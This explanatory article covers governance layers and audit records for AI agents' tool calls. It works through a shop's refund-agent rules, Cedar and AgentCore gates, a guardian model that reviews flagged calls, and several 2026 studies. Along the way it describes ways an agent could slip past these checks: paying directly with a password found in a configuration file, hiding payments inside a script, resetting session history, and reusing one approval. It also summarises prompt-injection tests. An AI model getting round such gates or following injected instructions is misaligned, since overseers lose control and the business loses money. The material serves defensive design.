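# Audit trails for AI actions: recording why an action passed and what would have blocked it

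## What a governance layer decides and records

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay out a refund. Some companies put another piece of software, called a governance layer, between the agent and those tools. The layer checks each action the agent proposes against constraints that people wrote beforehand, allows or blocks it, and records what it did. These records make up an audit trail. A good audit trail lets someone who wasn't there find out months later what the agent did and why the layer allowed it.

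### From a tool call to a verdict

A language model produces only text, so the governance layer has a written request to check. A developer gives the model a description of each tool, and to use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to use. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then either calls another tool or finishes. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a call consists of little more than a method name, the tool's name and a set of named arguments (*Tools*, 2026).

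A gate is the part of the governance layer that evaluates one proposed action before it executes and returns a verdict. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a commercial gate in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service, using a refund as its example. The agent calls a refund tool for order 12345 and an amount of 450. A gateway reads the user's identity from a login token and the tool, order and amount from the call, and combines them into one query. A policy engine then checks the query against stored rules to determine whether this user may take this action on this resource with these arguments. One rule allows the user "refund-agent" to process refunds below 500 dollars, so the call passes.

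All of this happens outside the agent's code, so a confused or manipulated model cannot override the check, though it could still bypass it if there is another route to the tool. Some tools also run where the company cannot check calls before they run. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the company's application normally sees a search only after it has run. The company can control such a tool by switching it on or off.

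Deciding and enforcing are separate jobs, even where one product does both. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes the verdict, from a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. If the agent had asked for 600 dollars under that same rule, and no other rule permitted it, the decision point would have returned "deny" and the enforcement point would have withheld the call from the refund tool. Without an enforcement point, the money would leave even though the verdict was correct. An opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, argues that most companies are in roughly this position with their AI systems, able to score risks and log events but with no enforcement point in the live path. The article gives no figures for this, so it is one practitioner's impression. Sometimes the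 gap is deliberate. AWS's gate has a log-only mode, which evaluates every call and logs the verdict without acting on it, so that a company can try out its rules. A stored "deny" is therefore evidence that a call was stopped only if the record also shows that the gate was not in log-only mode.

NIST's glossary has a third component, the policy information point, which supplies facts needed for the decision. A refund call contains an order number and an amount but not the customer's refund history, and the Model Context Protocol has no session from which a server could recover it, so the company has to fetch it from its own records. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule's condition in the AWS product can refer to the tool call's arguments and the login token. If the agent supplies the refund count as an argument, a rule about refund counts is only as reliable as the agent.

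### Where the idea comes from

The arrangement is some fifty years older than AI agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that any of them might be hostile. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported a panel's solution, called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, check every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

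Anderson showed how demanding these conditions were using a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. The same questions apply to a gate for agents. Anderson also listed matters that the concept leaves out, including establishing who the user is. If a gate receives the wrong identity, it will apply its rules to the wrong person.

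Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes a guard that stands in front of a valued resource and decides whether the source of a request may perform the operation. Engineers separate the guard from the resource to keep the guard simple. The resource must still work correctly, because the guard can't help if a payment system pays the wrong sum after the guard has approved the right one. Lampson's later *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (2006) shows the guard with an audit log attached. One of its sample rules lets a user named Jones pay invoice 432 on account Q34, which is close to a rule for a refund agent.

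Research on systems of many software agents also concluded that an external mechanism should enforce the rules between agents, because the agents' own compliance is not enough. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) traces its governance layer to this principle, known as "law-governed interaction". It also draws on an older distinction between blocking a forbidden action beforehand and penalising it afterwards. The preprint tests its own prototype, on simulated robots only. Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, and the rival methods that also checked actions before execution did equally well. The result supports checking beforehand in general more than this particular design, and some unauthorised actions got through even in simulation.

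### An activity log and a decision record

An ordinary activity log lists events. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* similarly defines auditing as recording "who did what to whom" and examining it later. Lampson's account of the guard adds auditing of the guard's decisions, so that people can later work out "what happened and why". For a refund, an activity log holds the time, the user, the tool, the amount and whether the payment went through. A decision record also holds the facts that the gate used and the rules that it applied to them. This covers why the gate allowed the action, but not why the model proposed it.

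Many systems fall between the two. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the software calling a tool log its use for audit purposes, which on its own yields an activity log. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, a log entry can also include the verdict, "allow" or "forbid", and a readable reason for it (Kubernetes, *Audit Annotations*). Such reasons vary in precision. Until January 2026, when a policy caused a request to Amazon's cloud to fail, the error message gave only the type of policy, so a customer with a dozen policies of that type had to search through them. Amazon then began to include the identifier of the exact policy for requests within one account or organisation (AWS, 2026).

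Error messages of this kind cover denials, but Lampson gives a reason to worry more about approvals. People with too little access complain at once because they cannot get their work done, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. If an agent pays a refund it should have refused, the satisfied customer does not complain, so the record of why the refund passed may be the only place where the mistake shows.

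### The refund agent

Consider a shop whose support staff use an agent to issue refunds. The shop has given its gate five rules, two that permit and three that forbid:

- P1 permits a refund of up to 500 euros when support staff request it.
- P2 permits a refund of up to 5,000 euros for any role, if a manager's approval is on record.
- F1 forbids payment to an account other than the original one.
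- F2 forbids a refund when the customer has had four or more in the past 30 days.
- F3 forbids a refund to a customer whom the shop has flagged for fraud.

Rules like these can conflict, or none may apply, so the gate needs a convention for both cases. The shop's gate follows the convention of Cedar, the open-source language customers use to write rules for AWS's gate. Cedar's authorizer, the program that evaluates the rules, checks every rule against the request. If any forbidding rule matches, the verdict is deny, even if permitting rules also match. If only permitting rules match, the verdict is allow. If no rule matches, the verdict is deny.

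Along with the verdict, the authorizer returns the determining rules, the ones that matched and settled it. In an example from Cedar's documentation, a user named Jane wants to view a photo belonging to Kevin. One rule permits her to do anything with that photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private", as this one is. The verdict is deny, and the forbidding rule is the only determining rule. If no rule had matched, the verdict would still have been deny, but the list of determining rules would have been empty. Cedar calls the first outcome an explicit deny and the second an implicit deny. An implicit deny is harder to explain because there is no rule to point to.

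The convention makes rules easier to read. Only permits grant access, so a reader needs to understand only what each rule states. A forbid still applies even if someone later adds a conflicting permit. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's authorizer has both properties and that the order in which it evaluates the rules doesn't affect the decision.

Cedar's treatment of errors is more debatable. When a rule cannot be evaluated, say because a fact is missing, the authorizer skips it and reports the error alongside the verdict. The designers wanted to prevent one faulty rule from making an application with 100 sound rules refuse everything. But if the shop's refund count is missing and F2 fails as a result, P1 may let the payment through on its own. Applications can read the reported errors and respond more strictly, and they probably should when the skipped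 rule is a forbidding one that protects money.

Three requests now reach the gate. All come from support staff, none has a manager's approval, and none of the customers has a fraud flag.

| Request | Amount | Account | Refunds in the past 30 days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 euros | original | 2 | passes |
| B | 480 euros | different | 5 | blocked |
| C | 900 euros | original | 2 | blocked |

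An activity log would show one payment and two failures. B and C fail for different reasons, and the staff member who made them needs to respond to each differently, but the log would not show the difference.

### Four meanings of one question

An auditor looking at these verdicts is likely to ask which constraint would have blocked the action. That question has at least four meanings. The gate must compute the answer to each one differently, and an answer to one can badly mislead somebody who meant another.

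The auditor may want to know which constraint a passed action came closest to breaking. This question makes sense where a rule sets a number, as P1 does for the amount and F2 for the count of refunds. It makes less sense for F3, because a customer either has a fraud flag or doesn't. Somebody must also choose a common scale before comparing a distance in euros with a distance in refunds, so deciding which constraint was closest always involves human judgement.

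The auditor may instead want to know every constraint that changing a single fact would have triggered, regardless of distance. F1 would block request A if the money went to a different account, and F3 would block it if the customer had a fraud flag. "A single fact" needs careful definition, because replacing the customer may change both the refund history and the fraud flag, and several constraints may then apply at once.

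When an action is blocked, people often ask what else would block it once the first obstacle is removed. Suppose a customer with a fraud flag asks for a refund to a new account. If the shop clears the flag, F1 still blocks the payment, and if the customer then agrees to use the original account, the refund still needs a permit. If the system reports only one obstacle at a time, people have to clear each one and try again to discover the next. Similarly, when several types of policy deny a request on Amazon Web Services, the error message includes only one of them, and Amazon advises customers to review all the policies that apply.

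Finally, the constraint that would have blocked an action may belong to another version of the rules. If the shop lowered P1's limit to 450 euros, request A would fail on the same facts. Kubernetes can record this kind of answer as it processes requests. An operator can set a stricter standard for audit only, alongside the enforced one, and Kubernetes then logs that a request "would violate" the stricter standard, and on which settings. AWS customers can do much the same with draft rules in log-only mode. This meaning of "what would have blocked it" is the most likely to cause unfairness, because an auditor could wrongly treat a refund that was within the rules on Monday as a breach of a limit the shop introduced on Friday. The auditor can avoid this mistake only if the record shows which version of the rules the gate applied.

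## Choosing a check that can state its reasons

Whether people can answer any of these questions from a record depends on the kind of check that produced the verdict. A gate that compares a request with rules can store the rules that matched. If a manager reads the request and clicks "approve", the gate can store the click and anything the manager typed, but nobody can rerun the manager's judgment later. Designers choose mainly among five kinds of check and often combine them.

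| Check | Same input, same verdict? | What it can give as a reason | Delay | Source of false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | yes | every rule that matched, if it evaluates them all | under a millisecond in prototypes | badly written rules, wrong facts |
| Logic solver | yes, if it finishes | a group of conflicting constraints, perhaps one of several | varies, needs a time limit | the same, plus errors in translating policy into logic |
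| Rule about earlier steps | yes, if the history counts as input | the rule and the earlier events it matched | can grow with the history | the same as a rule engine, plus missing or late events |
| Language model as reviewer | not guaranteed | a sentence the model wrote | seconds | the model's misjudgements |
| Human approver | no | whatever the person writes down | as long as the person takes | haste, caution, missing context |

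### Where the gate sits

None of these checks can explain an action that never reached it. The AgentCore gateway that checked the 450-dollar refund intercepts each tool call and logs the verdict. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's code, the check works the same however developers build the agent, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains.

The protection covers only tool traffic that goes through the gateway, as AWS notes. If the refund agent can also write and run code, and finds a password for the payment system in a configuration file, it can send a payment directly. The gate receives no request and writes no decision record, so the payment doesn't appear in the audit trail. The payment system's own log will still show it, and the shop can search that log for payments without a matching decision record. The shop can also prevent most such payments by giving the password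 only to the gateway.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the gate, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the gate itself and may skip it. They argue that only enforced compliance gives guarantees, and that even these assume the gate observes everything the agent does. An agent that can run code may start other programs that the gate does not observe, so for high-risk uses they recommend limiting code execution or confining it to a closed environment. Even a script that passes through the gate can hide actions, because a gate that treats "run this script" as one action does not detect ten payments made inside the script.

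A gateway can also leave a gap in the record when it works as intended. According to AWS, AgentCore omits tools that the rules deny from the list it gives an agent. An agent is unlikely to request a tool it has no description of, so an auditor who finds no denials for that tool learns little about what the agent would have tried.

### Rules and solvers

A rule engine such as Cedar evaluates one request at a time. The same request gets the same answer whatever happened before it (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). An auditor who has the request, the facts and the rules can rerun the evaluation and should find that the same rules determined the answer.

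An engine can be designed to list all its reasons or only the first. Cedar evaluates every rule, so it would return both F1 and F2 for request B, which has a different account and five recent refunds. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) run in a fixed order and stop at the first rejection, so the record for request B would contain only F1.

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent using gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, completed 29.6 per cent of tasks correctly without gates and 42.0 per cent with four of them. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The researchers compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task. The cancellation gate had blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A baggage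 gate had blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of the correct solution. Both gates were deterministic and gave a reason for every rejection, so a reason that anyone can re-evaluate may still come from a bad rule.

Some of these mistakes are tiny. An example in Amazon's documentation sets a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests whether the amount is less than 500. A refund of exactly $500 would fail, and the record would correctly show that no rule permitted it, even though the company meant to allow it.

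A logic solver takes constraints written as formulas and determines whether any combination of values satisfies all of them, so a single query can cover many requests. When a customer describes a rule in plain English, AWS uses automated reasoning to find drafts of the rule that permit too much, permit too little or contain conditions that nothing can satisfy.

A solver could also help with live requests when a fact is missing. Suppose the shop's list of past refunds is offline. Request C is for 900 euros without a manager's approval, so a solver could show that it fails regardless of the refund count. Request A passes with two past refunds and fails with four, so the solver would report that the available facts are not enough to decide it.

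When a request cannot satisfy the constraints, many solvers can return a group of constraints that conflict with it. Other groups may conflict too, but finding them takes separate queries. A pass is harder to explain because there is no conflict to report. Solving time depends on the formulas and can grow steeply, so a gate needs a time limit. The same request may finish within that limit on a fast machine but time out on a slower one. Reddy and colleagues chose small hand-written checks over a solver to keep their gates lightweight.

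### Rules about earlier steps

Some constraints apply to a sequence of actions. An agent preparing a report might read customer records, open financial data, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result to someone outside the company. The company may allow each step on its own, but the email could be a violation because of what the agent read before writing it. This scenario comes from Kaptein and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Policies on Paths", where a path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task, each with its type, input and output.

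They write a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ). *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ holds facts about all the company's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate the policy. One policy, for high-risk agents, returns 1 if *s* is an external action and *P* contains no human approval step. When the agent first tries to send the report, the policy returns 1, and the gate holds the email and requests a person's approval. If the person approves, the approval becomes a step in the path. When the agent proposes the same email again, the policy returns 0, and the email can go out unless another policy flags it.

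The verdict changed because the path is part of the input. The paper requires the function to return the same result whenever the path, action and shared facts are the same, because auditors could not otherwise verify the log. To keep evaluation fast, it proposes a short running summary of the path that records, for example, whether an approval has occurred and how sensitive the data was. An auditor can re-evaluate the verdict from a stored summary, but needs the steps themselves to find out who approved which email.

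Combining several policies makes the reason for a block less clear. The engine computes a total score, *v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Three policies that each return 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A gate that blocks above 0.5 would block the action, although no single policy would have. An accurate record must therefore contain all the scores and the threshold. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a layer, and nobody has yet calibrated the scores in its product against real violations.

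Amazon's AgentCore supports rules of this kind, written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was granted within the past hour. This is stricter than the policy for the report, which any earlier approval in the path would satisfy, even one for a different email. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that each approval covers only one transfer.

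The gate keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Anyone who starts a new session therefore starts with an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier approval will block the action, which is safe, but a rule that forbids a fourth transfer will start counting from zero again. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The shop also could not write F2 this way, because a condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours and F2 counts refunds over 30 days.

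Simultaneous requests can also get past a cap on total transfers. InfoQ recounts Amazon's example of a 5,000-dollar cap and three 2,000-dollar transfers requested before any has settled. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. Each approval under the faulty rule was correct given the history at that moment, so to find the mistake an auditor needs to know which events the gate had received and in what order.

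Rules about history have other drawbacks. They can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and the automated reasoning that works on ordinary Cedar rules does not work on them. When a customer adds or updates one, AWS also ends the open sessions so that the gate does not apply new rules to a history recorded under the old ones.

### A language model as reviewer

Rules and solvers need a policy that can be stated precisely. Some developers use a second language model to judge the less precise question of whether an unexpected tool call is a sensible step towards what the user asked for. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a design that consults this model only when a check that needs less compute has flagged the call.

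The design is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page the agent will read. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a plan called an intent graph. The plan lists the goals, the tools allowed for each goal, limits on some arguments and any necessary order. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan. In one example, a user asks who is coming to a networking event, and the event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan covers only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

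Plans often omit something the agent legitimately needs, so flagged calls go to a reasoning model that Shavit calls a guardian. It receives the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and their arguments, the flagged call and the reason for the flag. It does not receive the tools' outputs, because an attacker may have written them. The guardian either allows the call or keeps the flag, and gives a one-sentence justification. If it fails or returns something unreadable, the flag stays.

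Shavit replayed logged runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and reported results on 76 tasks not used in the design. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 45.7 per cent of the attacked runs. The plan check reduced this to 3.3 per cent but flagged at least one call in 40 per cent of harmless tasks. The guardian then reviewed 311 flagged calls and allowed 23 of the 73 harmless ones and 1 of the 238 malicious ones. A review took a median of 3.6 seconds, compared with 5.7 microseconds for the plan check. In the leanest version, which exempted lookups of the user's own data, 21 per cent of harmless tasks still had a flag after review.

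These figures probably overstate how secure the design is. The replay assumes that an agent would not look for another route after a block, and Shavit did not test attacks written to persuade the guardian. The logs also come from a 2024 model. When Shavit tried a newer one in a small live test, the hidden instructions failed in all 20 runs without any defence, so the audit had nothing to prevent.

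For an audit trail, the important difference between the two stages is the evidence they leave. When the plan check blocks the email, the reason is that the email tool is not in the plan, and anyone with the stored plan and the call can repeat the check. The record must include the plan because a model wrote it and might write a different one next time. When the guardian allows a call, the reason is a sentence in which the guardian explains its own verdict. A second run might produce a different sentence or even a different verdict, and Shavit did not measure how often this happens. Even a consistent sentence might not describe what produced the verdict. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, cite research showing that models' stated reasoning can leave out factors that influenced their answers.

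An auditor can still verify parts of a model's stated reasons. In 292 of the 311 reviews, the guardian ran small pieces of code, for instance to test whether a recipient's name appeared in the user's request. If the record keeps the code and its result, the auditor can repeat that part of the review. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating a model's review as one more step in the agent's path. A fixed rule can then require a review that returned "allow", and an auditor can re-evaluate whether the rule held, though not whether the review was right.

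### A person as approver

Human approval fits into a path in the same way. A person can weigh circumstances that no rule anticipated, but two managers may decide the same request differently, and so may one manager on two different days. Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval cannot be a company's only control, because a large set of agents produces more requests than people can properly review, and a reviewer with too much to read in too little time may approve everything. Kaptein and colleagues offer no measurements of this, but Shavit's results suggest that if every flag from the full plan check went to staff, they would have to review four in ten harmless tasks.

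The record of an approval should include what the approver saw on the screen, because an approval of "refund, 900 euros" means less if the screen left out the customer's fraud flag. Any reason the approver writes down is testimony too, although an auditor can at least question them about it later.

Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose a manager approves a 900-euro refund on Monday, the shop flags the customer for fraud on Tuesday, and the agent sends the payment on Wednesday. In Zhu and Wang's design, the approval would start a new decision. The gate would load the current facts and evaluate the action again, so F3 would block the payment. Their prototype stops at the draft stage, so they did not test this step.

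### Checking the agent's own explanation

The agent can also explain itself when it proposes an action. A free-text explanation is weak evidence, for the same reasons as the guardian's sentence. Zhu and Wang instead have the agent fill in a form with claims that a server can verify. The form lists the action's purpose, the tool, the policy that supposedly permits the action, its expected effect, its risk level, and any untrusted material the agent relied on. The server compares these claims with facts it holds independently, including a record of what the user asked for.

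Suppose a staff member asks for a refund of up to 480 euros. The amount in the call must be no higher than the amount the agent claims, and the claimed amount must be no higher than 480. If the agent claims 480 but the call contains 900, the server denies the call. The server also denies it if both amounts are 900, because the staff member asked for at most 480. If facts are missing or there is a lesser problem, such as an understated risk, the action goes to human review. High-risk actions also go to human review, even if every claim is correct. The final verdict is the strictest of those from the ordinary permission check, the check of the claims and the controls on the action's effects, so a persuasive explanation cannot get an agent anything the other checks would refuse.

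Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. A gate that accepted any written justification allowed 60 of the 96. A gate that required a correctly completed form, but didn't verify its contents, still allowed 55. The full check allowed none. The expected answers came from the same specification as the software, so the result shows that the prototype follows its own rules, but it is little evidence of how the prototype would handle real attacks.

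In a test adapted from AgentDojo, ordinary controls sent all 12 attacks to human review because payments are high-risk. With the full check, the server denied all 12, and the reason changed from "high risk" to a specific mismatch between the payment and the user's task. The method improved the explanation in this test but stopped no additional attacks.

Language models can make mistakes when filling in the form. Four models were tested on 12 invented tasks, twice each. Two got the expected verdict every time, but another got it in only 7 of 24 attempts. A badly completed form can hold up a harmless action. The check itself is quick, taking about a third of a millisecond or less in 95 per cent of cases on one machine. Both authors are affiliated with Accentrust, the company behind the public framework that the method builds on, and they have not released the code. The method also depends on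 the server's facts being correct, so a truthful claim will fail if the shop has the wrong account on file for a customer.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, time out or lose access to its rules. The company has to decide in advance whether actions should then stop (failing closed) or continue (failing open).

Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. Failing closed also keeps an attacker from bypassing a gate by crashing it. However, one broken component can then stop every agent in the company, so Kaptein and colleagues call for backup systems and health monitoring. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice. If one of their gates hits an error, the software records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug doesn't create new false blocks. That is reasonable in a simulated airline, where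 a wrong cancellation harms no one. A company can also choose differently for each tool. For example, the shop could let its agent look up orders during an outage but hold all refunds. Shavit's results give this some support, since exempting lookups of the user's own data did not make attacks more likely to succeed at their harmful step.

Whichever default the company chooses, the record must distinguish a failure to evaluate an action from a verdict on it. According to AWS, an AgentCore gateway that lacks the permissions to evaluate rules denies every tool call, even where a permit rule exists. An auditor who read those denials as verdicts would look for a constraint that never applied. The error messages allow the distinction. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno tested a preview version and got one type of error when the evaluation failed and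 another when a policy denied the call.

The entry for a failure should therefore show that the gate reached no verdict, what broke, which default applied and whether the action ran. For actions that went ahead, the company also needs the full request and the facts at the time, so that it can evaluate them once the gate is working and find any payments the gate would have blocked. A crashed gate cannot write this entry, so the enforcement point or another running component has to do it. Otherwise a fail-open outage, like a bypass, leaves payments with no decision record.

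## Writing the record of each decision

By the time an auditor reads a decision record, the customer's refund count will have changed and the shop may have rewritten its rules. The governance layer therefore has to store the data and rules behind each verdict when the gate uses them.

### The fields and the questions they answer

The record needs the name of the tool the agent asked to use and every argument, exactly as the agent proposed them. "Refund for a customer" is too vague, because the shop's rules test the amount and the account. If the layer can alter a request before running it, the record needs both versions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a gate that can allow an action, deny it, modify its arguments or pass it to a person. If such a gate reduced a refund from 900 euros to 500, an auditor who saw only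 the proposal could not tell that the shop had paid 500.

*Who acted, and for whom?* The record should identify the person making the request, because P1 depends on their role, and the agent, because a software fault would affect everyone who used the same version of it. It should also show how the layer established their identities, for example from a login token.

For each fact the gate used, the record needs the value, its source (such as the shop's ledger or the agent itself) and the time the gate read it. The time matters because a refund count read an hour before the verdict may have been out of date.

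The record should identify the rules that applied to the decision. A version number is enough if the organization keeps the text of every old version. The record should also include the version of the gate's software and whether the gate was enforcing the rules or only logging.

The record should include the result of every rule. For request C, the 900-euro refund, Cedar's list of determining rules would be empty, but a full list of results would show that P1 did not match because of the amount and P2 did not match because the approval was missing. Errors have to be recorded separately from "did not match", as when F2 could not be evaluated because the refund count is missing.

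*What was the verdict?* This field holds "allow" or "deny" and the determining rules.

The record should state whether a person approved the action and, if so, name the approver, the time, the exact action approved and what the approver saw. It should also count how many times the agent has used the approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which agents that retried a task or resumed after a crash acted on a single approval several times. Each attempt had received a fresh single-use token, so every token looked valid. The paper also cites a study in which researchers ran a monitor over existing logs of agents' actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

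The gate reaches its verdict before the action has any effect, so the layer should write the verdict before the tool runs and add the effect afterwards under the same identifier. If the connection drops in the middle of a payment, the record will contain a verdict without an effect, and the auditor will know to check the payment system.

### The record for request A

Request A was a refund of 480 euros to the original account. Its record could look like the example below, where the identifiers and times are invented and K-4471 is the shop's reference for a bank account.

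| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-20931, 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Action | issue_refund: order 88213, 480.00 euros, account K-4471 |
| Origin of arguments | order number and amount from the staff member's message; account from the order record |
| Agent | refund agent, version 12 |
| Acting for | staff member S-207, role "support staff", from the login token |
| Facts, all read at 10:42:06 | original account K-4471 (order record); 2 refunds in the past 30 days (refund ledger); no fraud flag (customer database); no manager's approval (approvals list) |
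| Rules | refund rules version 14, gate software version 3.2, enforced |
| Result of P1 | matched: support staff, and 480 is no more than 500 |
| Result of P2 | did not match: no manager's approval |
| Result of F1 | did not match: same account |
| Result of F2 | did not match: 2 is fewer than 4 |
| Result of F3 | did not match: no fraud flag |
| Verdict | allow; determining rule P1 |
| Human approval | none |
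| Effect | 480.00 euros paid to K-4471 at 10:42:09, transaction T-55190 |

With this record and the text of version 14, an auditor can re-evaluate all five rules by hand. The results for F1, F2 and F3 aren't needed to justify the payment, but the auditor would start from them to work out what would have blocked it.

### Three formats compared

Existing formats cover these fields unevenly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software that checks and logs what agents do, and Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance* lists the 15 fields of the toolkit's audit entry. Open Policy Agent is a policy engine that many kinds of software can query for a verdict, and its *Decision Logs* describes the entry the engine writes for each query.

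| Question | Microsoft | Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | the resource; arguments only as free-form data | everything the caller sent as input |
| Agent and person | the agent; the person only as free-form data | the calling client; others only if in the input |
| Facts and sources | only as free-form data | the input, plus some answers from outside services |
| Version of the rules | no field | revision of each set of rules |
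| Rules evaluated | one matched rule | identifiers of rules that evaluated successfully |
| Verdict | yes | yes |
| Human approval | no field | only if in the input |
| Effect | success, failure, denied or error | no field |

Request B matched both F1 and F2, but Microsoft's entry has room for only one matched rule. A developer can put the other in the free-form data, along with the rule version and any approval. Each company would then choose its own layout, and an auditor would have to learn every one. The tutorial also shows how to send entries to a database, but its example saves only nine of the 15 fields. It leaves out the matched rule, the readable policy result and the free-form data, so a company that copied the example would store each verdict without the reasons for it.

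Open Policy Agent records more of what is needed to replay a decision. If a rule queries an outside service, the log can keep the answer, so that someone can evaluate the request again later without the service. The software drops these answers when an entry gets too large. Open Policy Agent does not carry out actions, so its log can't contain their effects. But it returns an identifier with each verdict, and the calling software can store that identifier next to the payment.

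Customers can also configure Open Policy Agent to discard log entries. One example in its documentation discards the entry for every request that a particular rule allowed. This saves space but removes records of approvals, and Lampson expected mistakes in approvals to go unnoticed. The software also drops entries that exceed a rate limit the customer has set.

In Tallam's architecture, one component decides whether to allow an action, and existing controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision. A single evidence record links the decision to what each control did, so if the gate denied a payment but the network let it through, the record would contain both facts. Tallam reports that a reference implementation of the deciding component could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, but has not tested the whole architecture with working agents. A shop could get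 much of the same benefit by using one decision identifier in all its logs.

### A test with six audit questions

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) tested whether a fuller record helps an auditor, using a prototype that chooses between several ways of reaching a goal. If a compliance officer asks for a report on European data, for instance, the prototype rules out a summarising service hosted in the United States, picks a permitted alternative, and records both the choice and the rejected options.

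The test used Gatekeeper, a public library of 49 policies for Kubernetes that comes with sample requests and the correct verdict for each. Ten of the policies had both a compliant and a non-compliant sample. Chernov gave the prototype each pair, in both orders, as two ways to reach the same goal. The prototype chose the compliant one in all 20 trials.

Chernov then compared which of six questions an auditor could answer from the prototype's record alone and from the log of an ordinary admission check, which accepts or rejects a single request. An auditor could tell from the log whether the check admitted the request and, if not, why. An auditor with the prototype's record could also tell which option the system used, what else it considered, whether a compliant alternative existed, and whether someone can re-derive the decision.

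Chernov built the system and wrote the questions, which favour it. Three of the four questions the log failed are about choosing between options, but an admission check receives only one. These three would matter little for the refund agent, whose gate also judges one request at a time. None of the six questions covers which facts the gate used or which version of the rules applied, and the prototype's record is weak on both. It stores no snapshot of the circumstances, and in the example Chernov prints, the policy's version appears only in the explanation of a rejection. If no option broke a rule, the record might not contain the version.

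The re-derivation test picked the highest-ranked option among those recorded as having passed, and this matched the system's choice in all ten decisions. An auditor can therefore verify the selection without the engine, the policies or the original inputs. Chernov concludes that an auditor can verify a decision this way, but the test took the rule results from the record, so if the engine had wrongly passed an option, the test would have reproduced the mistake. An auditor can check more with the record for request A because it contains the facts behind each result.

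The most useful finding may be how many policies the prototype's rules couldn't express. The first rule language could only compare one field with one value, which covered just 3 of the 49 policies. Real policies often apply to every item in a list, such as "every container's image must come from an allowed repository". After Chernov added rules about "all" or "any" items, the language covered 28. The other 21 need counting, arithmetic or more complex text matching. F2 counts refunds, so the language could express it only if the refund ledger supplied the total. If a gate's language can't express a policy, the company has to enforce it somewhere else, and the gate's record won't contain the result.

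The outside test cases also exposed errors in the prototype's verdicts. It first agreed with Gatekeeper on 37 of 42 cases, and all five disagreements involved exemptions that the prototype's rules could not express. After a correction it agreed on all 42, though these were the same cases that had revealed the fault. A second test, using Cedar's example policies, showed that the prototype allowed anything that no rule forbade, so rules that permit an action had no effect. Once corrected, it agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests and wrongly denied the other three. However, 71 of the 78 correct verdicts were denials, which are easy to match when the default is to deny.

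### Where the arguments came from

The record for request A traces each argument to its source. Suppose instead that a customer asks by email for the money to go to another account, K-9920, and the agent copies that number into the call. The call is still correctly formed, with a tool, an order, an amount and an account. Only the recorded source of the account number would show that an outsider had chosen where the money went.

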